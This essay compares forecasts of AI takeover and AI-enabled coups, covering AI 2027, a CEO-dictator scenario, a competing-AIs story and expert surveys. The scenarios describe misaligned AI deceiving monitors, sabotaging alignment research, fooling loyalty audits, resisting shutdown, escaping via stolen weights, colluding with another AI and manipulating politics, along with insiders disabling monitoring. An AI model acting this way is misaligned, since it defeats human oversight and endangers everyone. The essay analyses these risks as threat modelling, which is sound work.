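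In an invented example, someone attempts an AI-enabled coup in each of 100 futures, and the AI is misaligned in 30 of them. If misaligned AI always keeps the power it seizes and aligned AI always hands it over, the result is 30 AI takeovers and 70 dictatorships. If nobody had attempted a coup, and people had found and fixed the misalignment in 10 of the 30 futures, there would have been 20 AI takeovers and 80 futures with no takeover by AI or humans. The coup attempts therefore caused 10 extra AI takeovers and 70 dictatorships, all in futures where nobody would otherwise have taken over. The example leaves out any later AI takeovers that a dictator might prevent by ending the race, which would count in favor of the original objection.

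Another participant doubted that AI takeover would become much less likely after a coup. The reply made three points:

- Countries would still be racing each other, perhaps just as recklessly.
- A misaligned AI that had found a human leader useful for taking over the United States might keep using him while it gained more power.
- A world that let someone seize the United States had probably neglected basic precautions, including some that also protect against misaligned AI.

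Finnveden responded that AI powerful enough for a coup might also let a country with a big lead end the international race, but he conceded that this would not work if the race was very close. He also accepted that the AI might keep the leader as a front man. *AI-enabled coups* similarly allows that a coup relying on deceptively misaligned AI might succeed for a while before the AI seizes power itself.

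Weak security and poor testing make both AI takeover and coups by humans more likely, so a forecaster who learns that one was possible should usually raise their estimate for the other.

Fear of misalignment could instead discourage coups. Filan suggested that executives who had built AI with a secret loyalty ought to worry that it was also hiding something from them. Even if they were 95% sure of its loyalty, they would be taking a 1 in 20 chance of handing power to a misaligned AI, and people who run AI companies already have comfortable lives. Davidson was not convinced, because a company might have good evidence that its AI was aligned, and one that had released the system widely would already have accepted some risk of misalignment. But he agreed that a plotter would probably have to get the AI into the military faster than competitors could, and that a company worried about misalignment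 might hesitate to do that.

Docker asked about a third connection, in which a misaligned AI tricks a president or chief executive into staging a coup on its behalf. Davidson thinks people who attempt coups will mostly do so because they want power, as people always have. But he finds it very plausible that an AI could encourage someone who was already tempted, then carry out the coup in a way that let it take over later.

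So Davidson's two figures can't simply be added to get the risk of either kind of takeover. The total would be 20% if no future contained both, and 10% if neither ever happened without the other. He did not say how often he expected both to happen.

Many precautions would reduce both risks. Audits that look for secret loyalties might also find misaligned goals, and strong security makes it harder for either a person or an AI system to tamper with training. Davidson told AXRP that the main conflict is over whether to combine AI development into a single project. Combining it could slow a dangerous race, but very few people would then control the most powerful AI. He thinks a very carefully designed project could still be safer than the current situation, in which companies face few constraints. For preventing coups, he would prefer several well-regulated projects whose systems could check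 each other for secret loyalties. For example, one company's AI might control a military robot while another's could shut it down.

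## 2025: the two endings of AI 2027 and a scenario of one-man rule

In April 2025, the same month as Forethought's *AI-enabled coups*, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a story about a fictional American company called OpenBrain. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, leads this nonprofit, which writes detailed scenarios of how AI might develop. The story has two endings. In one, misaligned AI takes over and kills everyone. In the other, a small committee of executives and officials controls an obedient superintelligence, an AI much better than the best humans at every mental task.

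*AI 2027* gives no probability for either ending. In October 2025 the group published another story, by Alex Kastner, about a chief executive who secretly becomes ruler of the world. In it, members of the group put the chance that a chief executive uses AI to become dictator at between 2% and 20%, assuming that AI does not take over.

### The story up to the vote

In AI 2027, OpenBrain uses its AI systems to do AI research, and each system helps build the next. By September 2027 it has 300,000 copies of a model called Agent-4, which think roughly 50 times as fast as a human and together make a year's worth of progress every week. A Chinese company, DeepCent, is two months behind.

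Agent-4 is misaligned because of how OpenBrain trained it. Most of the training rewarded success at difficult tasks, and only a small part was meant to make the model honest. That part could not distinguish honest answers from answers that merely looked honest, except on a narrow range of questions with checkable answers. Agent-4 develops the goals of continuing its research and gaining influence, and it has almost no concern for what humans want. It plans to design its successor to serve Agent-4 instead of OpenBrain.

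Researchers find that adding random noise to Agent-4 makes it better at some alignment tasks, as if the noise were disrupting an effort to sabotage them. Probes of its internal activity also suggest that it thinks about deception and AI takeover surprisingly often. A whistleblower leaks the researchers' memo to the *New York Times*, and the government sets up an Oversight Committee of officials and company leaders. The committee has to decide whether to stop using Agent-4, although the evidence is inconclusive and stopping could give China the lead.

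### AI takes over, or a committee holds the power

In the race ending of *AI 2027*, OpenBrain keeps developing its AI, and the government deploys it throughout the military and among policymakers, partly because it performs so well on tests. The AI uses the race with China to argue for still wider deployment, which most of the people in charge already wanted. Once there are enough robots, it releases a biological weapon that kills all humans, then colonizes space. This is clearly an AI takeover, though people voluntarily hand over most of their power before the attack.

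In the slowdown ending, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down and reassess. OpenBrain cuts off the shared memory through which copies of Agent-4 coordinate, and isolated copies contradict one another when researchers question them. The researchers discover that Agent-4 has been hiding its results and shut it down. They replace it with a weaker model that reasons in readable English, so people can notice if it starts plotting. They learn from its reasoning how to train AI with the goals they intended, and this leads to a superintelligence by April 2028.

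The President has forced OpenBrain's five closest American competitors to sell it most of their computing power. The enlarged Oversight Committee has five to ten technology executives, from OpenBrain and its former competitors, and five to ten government officials, including the President. The full committee has to approve any change to the AI's goals. Members can read each other's conversations with the AI, which makes it harder for one of them to plot against the rest.

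The committee's ten to twenty members therefore control AI systems that could overpower everyone else. They allow a mostly fair presidential election in 2028 and give both major parties the same access to AI advice. But Kokotajlo and his co-authors do not expect this arrangement to last, because the public will eventually realize how much power the committee has and demand that it give some up.

They consider two outcomes plausible. If members disagree, those who favor democracy could alert Congress, which might gain control of the AI and later return power to the public. Or the committee could use its AI to end democracy, perhaps after purging some of its own members. Some members might simply want power. Others might fear that if they gave it up, someone else's superintelligence would uncover crimes they committed on the way to the top. The AI might also offer them a plan with very little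 risk of failure.

The slowdown ending therefore becomes a power grab if the committee keeps its power illegitimately, but not if it hands control to Congress. The story leaves open which happens. A forecaster who counted every future with such a committee as a power grab would get a higher probability than one who counted only those in which the committee refused to give up control.

The slowdown ending also contains parts of the other outcomes. China's AI is misaligned and secretly makes a deal with the American AI, betraying its own government in return for a share of the resources in space. In 2030 the two countries' AI systems help bring about a bloodless coup in China. In the United States many people live on a basic income, and some suggest asking the AI to guide society. Others object that the AI could persuade people of anything, so asking it for guidance would mean letting it decide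 humanity's future. This resembles the gradual disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

### How the group judges its own endings

Kokotajlo and his co-authors wrote the race ending first, based on what seemed most plausible to them. They then wrote the slowdown ending by asking what would most likely have kept humans in control from the same starting point. *AI 2027* says the second ending was harder to write because it had to reach a good outcome from a difficult situation.

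AI 2027 aimed for "predictive accuracy", but its story is only one of many possible futures. Having two endings does not mean that they are equally likely, and the 6–4 vote is an event in the story, not an estimate of the odds. The most detailed numerical forecasts are about the speed of AI progress, not who ends up in control.

The group prefers the choice to slow down but does not recommend the slowdown ending as a plan. That ending depends on optimistic assumptions about alignment, good luck and "virtuous people winning power struggles". Kastner's story later called the concentration of power in the committee "less-than-desirable", though it could end democracy. Kokotajlo was blunter, calling it a "terrifying path" in a September 2025 interview with Luisa Rodriguez of 80,000 Hours.

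*AI 2027* leaves open the possibility that the committee gives its power back, but some later summaries make the ending sound worse. 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026) summarizes the two endings as extinction or an "irreversible concentration of power". Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, summarizes them as "oligarchy or extinction" in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026).

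### Kokotajlo's own figures

In the September 2025 interview, Kokotajlo gave humanity roughly a 25% to 30% chance of reaching the future he hopes for, in which countries coordinate AI development and people decide democratically what values superintelligent AI should have. He expected the default path to lead to AI takeover and human extinction.

The remaining 70% to 75% covers AI takeover, any future in which a dictator or a small committee keeps control, and perhaps some tolerable futures that fall short of what he hopes for.

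When Rodriguez interviewed him again in July 2026, he ranked loss of control as his greatest worry and concentration of power second, ahead of a third world war, mass unemployment and misuse by weaker actors. Rodriguez and Cox (2026) quote him as saying that AI systems turning on humans was "more likely than not under current conditions". He saw "a very real chance" that the United States would stop being a democracy, but gave no number for it.

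The estimates from the two interviews, above 50% for AI takeover and at least 25% for the good future, do not imply that less than 25% remains for power grabs and everything else. The interviews were ten months apart, and the later estimate applies only if the race between AI developers continues, whereas the good future depends on governments changing those conditions.

### A chief executive becomes dictator

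Kastner's AI Futures Project story *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* begins in the same fictional 2027. OpenBrain's chief executive expects the government to take control of his company. He has private access to a version of the company's AI that never refuses a request, so he doesn't need to ask an engineer to commit treason.

In August he orders the AI to give the company's systems a secret loyalty to him. He tells a few submissive employees that he is investigating spies, and they give him the access he needs to switch off the monitoring. Copies of the AI then retrain OpenBrain's systems on corrupted data. When Agent-4 arrives, it appears to follow the company's official rules but serves the chief executive.

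The government sets up its Oversight Committee too late. Some members consider seizing more power, but Agent-4 talks them out of it by exaggerating the risks. Rival companies insist on inspecting OpenBrain's AI, which by then can fool their tests. The AI also writes better speeches for the chief executive than for his rivals and makes social media slightly more favorable to him. An ally wins the presidency and appoints the chief executive as an adviser, and he gradually replaces the other advisers with loyalists.

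He takes power without a military coup. Kastner compares him to a shogun, the military ruler who held real power in Japan while an emperor reigned. Congress and the President stay in office, and the public only slowly realizes who is in charge. The point of no return probably comes in August 2027, when the AI becomes loyal to him, although no one else notices.

In *AI 2027*, the government steps in before anyone has secretly gained control of the AI, so the chief executive has to share power. The committee in Kastner's scenario looks much the same from outside but has no real power. A forecaster who sees such a committee as protection against one-man rule therefore has to consider whether it would be in place before someone secretly gained control.

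### What the 2% to 20% covers

The range is for a single chief executive who uses AI to become dictator, assuming no AI takeover happens. The group says the probability would be higher if it included a few people seizing power together. It would presumably be higher still if it also included heads of state, whom Kastner mentions as another possible source of a power grab. The range is therefore too low as an estimate of the probability of any AI-enabled power grab.

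The group gave its range while discussing a chief executive who becomes dictator of the world, so the range can't be compared directly with Davidson's 10% estimate for a coup in the United States.

The range runs from the lowest to the highest guess among members of the same team, so it does not measure how uncertain any one member is. Those two guesses differ by a factor of ten, even though the members had discussed the same scenarios. The group did not say how many people answered or where most of the guesses fell.

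### Four assumptions, two of them in tension

Kastner's story depends on four assumptions:

- Developers solve alignment in time, so the most advanced AI systems have the goals their developers intend.
- Checking an AI system's goals remains difficult, so nobody discovers the secret loyalty.
- One company and one country are far ahead of the others.
- The head of that company wants power and takes the opportunity to seize it.

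The first two assumptions are in tension. If people cannot tell what goals an AI system has, it is hard to see how they could be sure of giving it the right ones. The group acknowledges this but thinks many people at leading AI companies hold both views. It notes that safety researchers tend to be more pessimistic about solving alignment and says the first assumption "might very well be false".

The tension would ease if good tests existed but nobody used them properly. An aligned AI would then be possible, and a plotter would only have to bypass the tests. The story begins roughly this way, with a chief executive who switches off monitoring in a company that never made security a priority. Later the AI defeats the tests by itself, and it becomes much less clear how anyone could know that it was aligned.

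The 2% to 20% range does not depend on all four assumptions, because a chief executive might instead rely on open loyalty or exclusive access, the other two risk factors in *AI-enabled coups*. Multiplying the probabilities of the four assumptions would therefore estimate only the chance of Kastner's route, not the chance that any chief executive becomes dictator.

The estimate also depends on why AI does not take over. Kastner thinks a takeover by a chief executive is less likely if alignment is so hard that only a government-led slowdown can solve it, because the government would then probably watch the companies closely. In an invented example, alignment is easy in half of the futures without an AI takeover, and a chief executive becomes dictator in 16% of those. In the other half, a slowdown solves alignment, and a chief executive becomes dictator in 4%. The overall probability of such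 a dictatorship is then 10%. If alignment is easy in only a quarter of the futures, the probability falls to 7%, even if chief executives are no less ambitious.

The group thinks a sufficiently concerned government could stop insiders from making AI loyal to them, and that this would be considerably easier than preventing misalignment. It suggests oversight that no employee can tamper with, and a rule that even AI systems used only inside a company must follow the company's published principles. If the group is right, that is a reason to expect fewer power grabs than AI takeovers, but only if governments act early enough.

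### Could an AI make someone ruler by giving small nudges?

The most detailed criticism of the story concerned its last stage. One commenter doubted that slightly biased media and discreet sabotage could make a chief executive more than ten times as likely to become world ruler. If his chance would otherwise be 1 in 1,000, a tenfold increase would raise it only to about 1 in 100. The commenter did not think TikTok could ever have put a pro-Chinese candidate in power in this way, and expected the losers to notice if someone tried anything much stronger.

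Kastner replied that the AI could tailor its messages to individuals and coordinate its influence over everyone at once. A chief executive would also start with power and could take credit for the new medicines and wealth that AI produced. Kokotajlo added that the AI might need only the political skill of a top human, because there would be millions of copies of it. By analogy, a million robots might defeat the US Army if they were merely expert fighters, though a single robot would have to be extraordinary.

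Another commenter pointed out that *AI 2027* describes the AI running this campaign as vastly better than humans at politics. The critic accepted the correction and agreed that the manipulation would more likely than not succeed with that level of skill. The commenters still disagreed about whether AI could become that good at politics within a few years, and whether political skill can achieve so much. A third participant said that research supports the claim that technology can influence large groups, but saw no evidence that it can make particular people take particular actions.

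A different objection applies to the first assumption. To pass a secret loyalty on to its successor, an AI must learn to deceive the people monitoring it. One commenter thought this training would probably make the AI misaligned in other ways too, and that the same skills would let it give its successor any goals it chose. The training may therefore make the AI more likely to deceive the chief executive it is meant to serve.

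At the end of the story, Kastner makes the related point that an AI loyal to the chief executive and an AI using him look "basically identical from the outside". Either one would help him gain power, flatter him in public and hide its goals from inspectors, so he cannot tell which he has. Like Filan, Kastner suggests that the risk of being used by the AI might deter plotters. But it would not deter overconfident people, and those who attempt to rule the world may well be overconfident.

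### Competing AIs and a plan to slow down

In early 2026 the group explored what happens if no company is far ahead, which removes the third of Kastner's assumptions. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a scenario by Steven Veld, gives OpenBrain two American competitors only a month behind. Agent-4 also resists shutdown in this scenario. Kokotajlo admitted that the slowdown ending of *AI 2027* was flawed because Agent-4 "just rolls over and dies", when it would probably have found a way to fight back.

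In the new story, Agent-4 lets Chinese hackers steal it, allies with China's misaligned AI and then spreads copies of itself around the world. More than a dozen governments start using it. The American government relies on an aligned AI from one of OpenBrain's competitors, and the three AI systems eventually make a deal to avoid war. The two misaligned systems get three quarters of the resources in space, and the aligned one gets the rest on behalf of the United States and its allies.

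Humans survive and still control Earth, so this is not a complete AI takeover. But they permanently lose most of what they could have achieved in space, which Veld considers a loss of three quarters of humanity's potential. A survey only about extinction would miss this outcome, and one about who controls Earth might count it as a success.

Veld thinks competition has mixed effects. Companies that fear falling behind spend less on safety, which increases the risk of catastrophe. But they also release powerful models sooner, so the public and the government learn what AI can do and watch the companies more closely. Veld expects this to reduce both loss of control and concentration of power. More companies also means more kinds of AI, which raises both the chance that at least one is aligned and the chance that at least one is not. In the story, competition does not keep power spread out for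 long, because the President later merges the companies, but the United States gives close allies votes on some of the most important decisions.

At one point in the story, the misaligned AI systems estimate that they have a 10% chance of taking over the world, which helps explain why they prefer a deal. This is the only probability of takeover in the story, and it is not the group's forecast.

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040*, which proposes "Plan A", an agreement between the United States and China to delay superintelligence until 2040 and verify each other's compliance. Under the plan, both countries pause for several years once AI is about as capable as the best human experts, and use that AI to work on alignment. AI companies also publish how they train their models. Kokotajlo told Axios that they should reveal "everything but the model weights", the numbers that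 make up a trained model.

The plan tries to reduce both risks. A slower pace gives researchers more time to prevent loss of control. It also lets other companies and countries catch up, so no one has a monopoly on powerful AI, and outsiders can check whether a company has built in values that favor its owners. Unlike the competition in Veld's story, the plan is meant to spread power without encouraging anyone to cut corners on safety.

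Around 2040, the plan would also give fully aligned AI control of systems such as nuclear weapons. Alexander explains that a president would still make everyday decisions, but the AI would refuse to launch missiles for someone attempting a coup. This protects against a human power grab only if the AI is aligned. If the researchers were wrong about that, giving it control of these weapons would make an AI takeover easier.

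The group puts the chance that governments adopt something like Plan A at 5% to 20%. Even if they do, Kokotajlo gives about a 15% chance of "total catastrophe", which he does not divide between AI takeover and other causes. At the top of the range, catastrophes under Plan A would add three percentage points to the overall risk:

0.20 × 0.15 = 0.03

At least 80% of futures would still lack the plan, so the total depends much more on his estimate that loss of control is more likely than not under current conditions.

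There may also be little time to adopt it. In the plan's story, an American president decides to seek the agreement in 2028 or 2029. In July 2026, Kokotajlo's median estimate was that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of 2028. On November 10, the AI Futures Project announced that the resulting rapid progress now looked likely to happen in 2027, before the president in the story proposes a deal.

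## 2026: Scott Alexander's estimate and its mixed remainder

Scott Alexander co-wrote *AI 2027* with Kokotajlo but thinks AI takeover is much less likely than Kokotajlo does. In *My AI Opinions*, posted on June 11, 2026, he gave a 20% chance that the first AI systems able to eliminate humanity will want to do it. If they don't eliminate humanity, he gave a 30% chance that something else permanently curtails humanity's potential. The two figures imply a total of 44%, more than twice the 20% he calls his p(doom). The other 24 percentage points include any harmful power grabs by humans.

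### A different point of no return

Alexander defines the point of no return as the point at which, if an AI wanted to eliminate humanity, people "would no longer have a plausible chance of stopping it". AI could reach this point by becoming able to kill everyone immediately, or by running so much of the economy and government that people could no longer coordinate to change course before it gained that ability. It must also be able to survive without people, so it needs a plan for producing power and operating data centers.

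Alexander's point of no return, unlike the one in Kastner's story, can pass without anything bad happening, because an AI that could eliminate humanity may not want to.

He gives a 50% chance of AGI by 2034, and a 50% chance that the point of no return comes less than ten years after AGI. In the scenario he considers most likely, that point comes in the late 2030s or early 2040s. But his 20% estimate applies to the first AIs that cross the point, whenever that happens, so it can't be compared directly with Christiano's estimates for the next one or three years.

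### Why 20% and not 50%

Alexander thinks the chance would be 50% if companies worked on safety only as much as normal commercial incentives encourage, and that their current efforts reduce it to 20%. Christiano's 2023 figures had a similar gap.

Alexander's main reason for the lower number is that AI might solve the alignment problem before it becomes dangerous enough to cross the point of no return. An AI no smarter than the best human researchers might be able to do this, because a company could run millions of copies of it for centuries of subjective time.

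A misaligned AI could sabotage alignment research while only pretending to try. Alexander replies that such an AI would want its successor to share its goals, so it would need to solve alignment too. It would have to do good research in secret while giving people fake results, which is harder than doing bad research. People might catch it with lie detectors, or by offering one AI a reward for exposing the others.

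Alexander admits he is probably more optimistic than most people in AI safety because he doesn't understand alignment techniques well enough to see their flaws.

### Adding the two figures

The 30% applies only to the 80 futures in a hundred in which the first AIs past the point don't eliminate humanity:

0.80 × 0.30 = 0.24

0.20 + 0.24 = 0.44

| What happens | Futures out of 100 |
|---|---|
| The first AIs past the point of no return eliminate humanity | 20 |
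| Something else permanently curtails humanity's potential | 24 |
| Neither | 56 |

This assumes that an AI that wanted to eliminate humanity would do so. The assumption is reasonable because, by definition, people could no longer stop the AI, but the AI might still choose a compromise, as the misaligned systems in Veld's story do.

The 20% is also rounded. Alexander says his real figure is probably a few points lower once he allows for a possible pause, and concedes that he may be too attached to a number that sounds neither too high nor too low. If the real figure were 17%, the total would be about 42%. He gives a 40% chance that the United States and China agree to a well-designed pause before the point of no return. If a pause removed the danger completely, his 20% would fall to 12%. He doesn't lower it that far because he expects pauses mainly in futures that would have gone fairly well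 anyway, and because a pause may only delay the danger.

Alexander still gives 20% as his p(doom) and describes dictatorship as a "sub-existential" catastrophe. But the other 24% consists of permanent losses, and broader definitions of existential catastrophe include such losses if they are drastic enough. The 24% also includes some risk of extinction, from an engineered disease that kills everyone. The 20% is therefore too low as a total even for someone who cares only about extinction.

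Not all of the other 56 futures are good. Alexander gives a 40% chance that the world in 2100 looks like utopia to the people living in it, but only a 20% chance that it would also look like utopia to us. The futures that only their inhabitants would call utopia include some in which entertainment keeps everyone very happy but displaces important parts of human life. A stricter forecaster might count some of those as a permanent loss.

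### Who is in control in the 24%

Alexander names three ways humanity could lose its potential without the first AIs eliminating it:

- The AIs are partly misaligned and limit humanity for their own reasons.
- The AIs are aligned to "a regime with abhorrent values".
- Something goes wrong on the way to superintelligence, such as a nuclear war or an engineered disease.

AI systems are in control in the first case, people are in the second, and perhaps no one is in the third. Alexander doesn't list gradual disempowerment, a slow transfer of the economy and government to AI, as a separate bad outcome, but it is one way to reach his point of no return.

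He doesn't divide the 24% among the three. The probability of AI takeover could therefore be anywhere from 20% to 44%, depending on how much of the remainder comes from partly misaligned AI. The share for abhorrent regimes could be anywhere from almost nothing to 24%.

Another of his estimates suggests the rough size of the third part. He thinks that during a 30-year pause humanity would have a 5% chance of destroying itself with bioweapons and a 5% chance with nuclear weapons. At the same rate, the roughly 15 years until his most likely point of no return would carry a risk of about 5%. An AI race could raise that risk, because a country about to lose might attack the likely winner. A risk of 5% or more would leave at most about 19 percentage points for partly misaligned AI and abhorrent regimes together, with no indication of how to split them.

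The ceiling of 24% also applies only to power grabs that turn out terribly. Alexander expects most successful coups to turn out fine, and those belong among the 56 futures. If, hypothetically, a coup succeeded in 12 futures out of 100 and a quarter of the resulting regimes were abhorrent, only three of the 12 would fall within the 24%. By contrast, Davidson's 10% for a coup in the United States counts every coup, however the new ruler behaves.

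Alexander's other remarks don't settle the human share either. Around New Year 2026 he wrote *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership*, a half-joking post for well-off people in Silicon Valley who feared missing out on AI wealth. In it he called futures ruled by oligarchs "a tiny shoreline of possibilities" between annihilation and abundance. In *Open Thread 415*, later in January, he thought he had got the tone wrong, and listed coups by AI company executives among several "serious concerns". Both descriptions could fit the same probability, since even a small chance of permanent oligarchy is serious.

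### Too many conspirators?

Alexander says he can't make the story of a corporate plot "hang together". The chief executive would need help from members of the alignment team and from the security staff who ought to notice unauthorized changes to the AI's values. Alexander compares this to a hospital's chief executive getting doctors to kill his political enemies through deliberate medical errors, a kind of conspiracy that is rare and difficult.

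He had explained the argument at greater length in January, in the comments on *On Owning Galaxies*, a post that argues property rights won't survive superintelligence. His example was OpenAI, which publishes a specification of how its models should behave and trains them to follow it. A chief executive who wanted the models' loyalty would have to say so in the public document or secretly train them on a different one. Training them secretly would require a loyal and extremely competent alignment team, and probably months of retraining without a whistleblower. The company would also need a lead so large that all the other companies and countries together couldn't stop it.

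One commenter replied that Stalin took over the Soviet Union largely by appointing loyal people, and that a chief executive may already have more control over who holds the key positions than Stalin had. Alexander answered that many people did speak up about Stalin, but Stalin had most of them killed, or no other authority was strong enough to act. He contrasted them with OpenAI's former alignment researchers, who had criticized their chief executive, quit and founded competitors. The answer is good as long as unhappy employees can turn to a government stronger than the company.

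Someone else asked whether the whole company could align its AI to its own interests at the world's expense. Nobody would then have to deceive the staff, which is the hardest part of the plot as Alexander describes it, and the staff might expect to share the gains. But many more people would know about the plot, and any of them could warn the government.

Another suggestion was to treat whatever document carries the company's digital signature as the official specification. The chief executive could keep the signing key and, after a series of steps that each looked harmless, replace the document at the last moment. But the replacement would work only if the AI looked up its current instructions and obeyed them. If training has already taught a model the old specification, publishing a new one doesn't change the model.

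However, some of the conspirators could be AI systems, as in Kastner's story, and this weakens Alexander's argument more than any of these replies. In January, Alexander accepted that AI systems might one day train other AI systems to follow the specification, but he thought this only moved the problem back a step. He also thought that a plot that waited for such automation would depend on implausible assumptions about "who has what permissions".

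Yet in his most likely scenario, automated alignment researchers match the best humans in the early 2030s, several years before the point of no return. By then, the human experts he relies on to refuse to take part in the plot or to expose it might be doing little of the work. A company could still require several people to approve any change to its AI's goals, but the protection would then come from that rule rather than from the number of people needed to train a model.

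The participants also disagreed about motive. Alexander thought an executive would have to be extraordinarily megalomaniacal to risk prison instead of settling for a trillion dollars. A commenter replied that a trillion dollars is nothing compared with ruling everything. When asked whether the plan would be a crime, Alexander, who is not a lawyer, suggested conspiracy to commit treason. He joked that, failing that, a California AI law would allow a fine of up to $100,000.

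### When the government is the plotter

Alexander finds a plot by a government, or by a faction within one, "scarier", but he is reassured that the American public would have many chances to discover and prevent it.

A government is harder to stop than a company, partly because a company's whistleblowers would turn to the government. Alexander expects that once officials understand what AI can do, they will watch AI executives as closely as they watch foreign rivals. He also expects the government to join the corporate board that can change an AI's instructions. Both changes would make it harder for a chief executive to seize power, but they would also give officials more influence over the AI they would need to seize power themselves.

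*By strong default, ASI will end liberal democracy* argues that an aligned superintelligence could defeat any opposition, for the same reasons that a misaligned one could defeat humanity. It also argues that a government agency is more likely to take such a system from a private company, using national security as a pretext, than to build one. If that is right, public opposition has to come before the AI is powerful enough to overcome it. Many people might also accept the government's explanation for taking control. One reader thought "strong default" overstated the case. The post sketches two possible ways to avoid the outcome, but both leave many problems unsolved.

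Alexander limits his reassurance to the United States. People in a country without a free press or competitive elections would have fewer chances to discover a plot and fewer ways to stop it.

### Would a secure dictator be cruel?

Alexander thinks things will probably go fine in most cases even if a coup succeeds. A dictator whose position is completely secure, in a world with plenty for everyone, has no reason to be brutal except sadism, and most people aren't that sadistic. As humanity spreads to other stars, most people will also live too far away for a dictator to control, because his orders can't travel faster than light.

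A post from spring 2026, *Vladimir Putin's CEV is probably not that bad*, defends a similar view in more detail. CEV stands for "coherent extrapolated volition", roughly what someone would want if they were wiser and could learn any fact they liked. The post argues that rulers do terrible things mostly because they have to buy off supporters and crush rivals to stay in power, and that without that pressure even Putin would probably want a world full of flourishing people.

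One commenter disagreed, arguing that plenty of people enjoy terrorizing others for its own sake, and that some would want a group they hate to exist and suffer. The commenter considered Putin with AGI worse in expectation than extinction. A very selfish ruler might also save most of the universe's resources to prolong his own life and keep only a small population at his mercy. The post's author replied that almost everyone wants children, and wants their children to have children, so their descendants would eventually fill the cosmos.

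*Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages* objects to using history as evidence that power corrupts, because every past ruler's power was limited, contested and temporary. But this also means nobody has tested the hopeful view that secure, unlimited power brings out the best in people.

The argument about Putin only partly supports Alexander's claim, because it concerns what a ruler would want after an enormous amount of reflection. A real dictator could skip the reflection and impose the opinions he already has. Alexander's point about sadism applies to most people, but most people would never try to take over the world. According to the post on Putin, though, reaching the top selects mainly for competence, while its critic thinks it selects first for callousness. Distance may not protect settlers either, because they would presumably bring AI systems with them,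 and those could be loyal to the dictator.

A ruler can also do permanent damage without being cruel. He might keep everyone comfortable but forbid any change he dislikes, and it isn't clear whether Alexander would call such a regime "abhorrent". One reader who commented on Forethought's article about human takeover found it "kind of embarrassing" how little the LessWrong community had thought about whether a typical future under human control of AI would be good. The reader wasn't confident that it would be, even with the US government in control. Someone with those doubts could agree with Alexander about how likely a coup is and still put far more of the resulting futures in the 24%.

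## 2026: a forecasting panel and 241 language models

Davidson, the AI Futures Project and Alexander made their estimates alone or in small teams, but two exercises in 2026 were much larger. The Forecasting Research Institute, which also reviewed the results of the 2022 tournament, asked a panel of experts about mass deaths from AI and, separately, about authoritarian rule. Julian Kauk, a researcher at the University of Jena, asked 241 language models how likely AI was to wipe out or permanently disempower humanity and what the most likely cause would be. Neither exercise gives a probability for AI takeover or for a power grab, although both sets of results look at first like divided estimates.

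### The panel's forecast of mass deaths

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) presents the ninth survey wave of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which the institute has surveyed since June 2025. The ninth wave ran from May 19 to June 10, 2026. At launch, the panel had more than 300 experts from computer science, economics, the AI industry and AI policy, along with 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. These are the sizes of the whole panel, not the number of respondents to any one survey.

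The panel estimated the chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than a tenth of the world's population within a five-year period. The experts gave estimates for two speeds of AI progress. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid scenario, AI can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks by 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) also gives the experts' estimates without an assumption about speed.

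| Median expert's probability | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| No assumption | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The 10% is therefore a conditional probability and is twice the experts' overall estimate for the same period. Optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress is more dangerous because it leaves governments and the public less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would prompt people to act before one killed a tenth of humanity.

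With rapid progress, the median expert gave a 15% chance to a catastrophe of this size from any cause by 2100. The institute also calculated AI's share of the risk for each expert, which avoids the problem with subtracting medians. The median share was 67% with rapid progress and about 30% with slow progress. Some experts who gave AI a high share argued that it is becoming so involved in every route to catastrophe that they could hardly imagine one without it. This makes the category very broad, because if AI plays some part in every future war, an expert could count almost any war as an AI catastrophe, regardless of who started or won it.

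The number of deaths also doesn't show who ends up in control. The panel's question would count the race ending of *AI 2027*, in which misaligned AI kills everyone. It would probably also count a pandemic that a terrorist designed with AI, even though the same governments might still be in office afterward. But it would not count an AI takeover that left people alive, or the outcome of Kastner's story, in which a chief executive quietly becomes ruler of the world.

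Christiano's 2023 estimates suggest how many AI takeovers a question about mass deaths could miss. Half of the probability he gave to AI takeover was for futures in which most people are still alive ten years after powerful AI arrives. If few people die in those futures, the question would not count them. It would also count some futures in which most people die for reasons other than AI takeover.

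The panel's figure covers any AI takeover that kills this many people, so an expert who gives 10% to all AI catastrophes of this size can't consistently give more than 10% to such takeovers. Kokotajlo expects the default path to end in AI takeover and human extinction, which makes him far more pessimistic than the median expert, even if that expert was thinking only of takeovers.

The panel also estimated the chance of a much smaller event, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. The median expert gave it 62%, the median superforecaster 70% and the public 35%. Forecasters most often expected the harm to come from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks, followed by autonomous or AI-assisted military systems. They ranked people deliberately using AI as a weapon lower. None of these causes is a seizure of power, though someone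 attempting one might use several of them.

### The forecast of authoritarian rule

The institute based its question about authoritarian rule on the Economist Intelligence Unit's Democracy Index, which rates how democratic countries are. The index currently classes two of the world's ten largest economies, China and Russia, as authoritarian. The median expert, making no assumption about AI, expected the number to stay at about two through 2040.

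With rapid AI progress, the median expert gave a roughly 25% chance that at least four of the ten would be authoritarian by 2040, and a 5% chance that five or more would be. Reaching four would require two of the other eight (the United States, Germany, Japan, the United Kingdom, India, France, Italy and Canada) to become authoritarian.

A power grab could occur without this event happening. If a small group used AI to seize the United States and no other democracy fell, the count would rise only to three, so the outcome that experts gave 25% would not have occurred. A power grab inside China or Russia would not change the count. The index might also be slow to reflect a case like Kastner's, in which Congress and the President stay in office while someone else rules.

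It can also happen without a power grab of the kind Davidson studies. For example, elected leaders in two countries might spend 15 years weakening the courts and the press, with AI playing only a small part. The experts who expected more authoritarian states argued that rapid AI progress would strengthen surveillance, censorship and repression. Those tools mostly help people who already hold office. A country that is authoritarian in 2040 could also still recover later.

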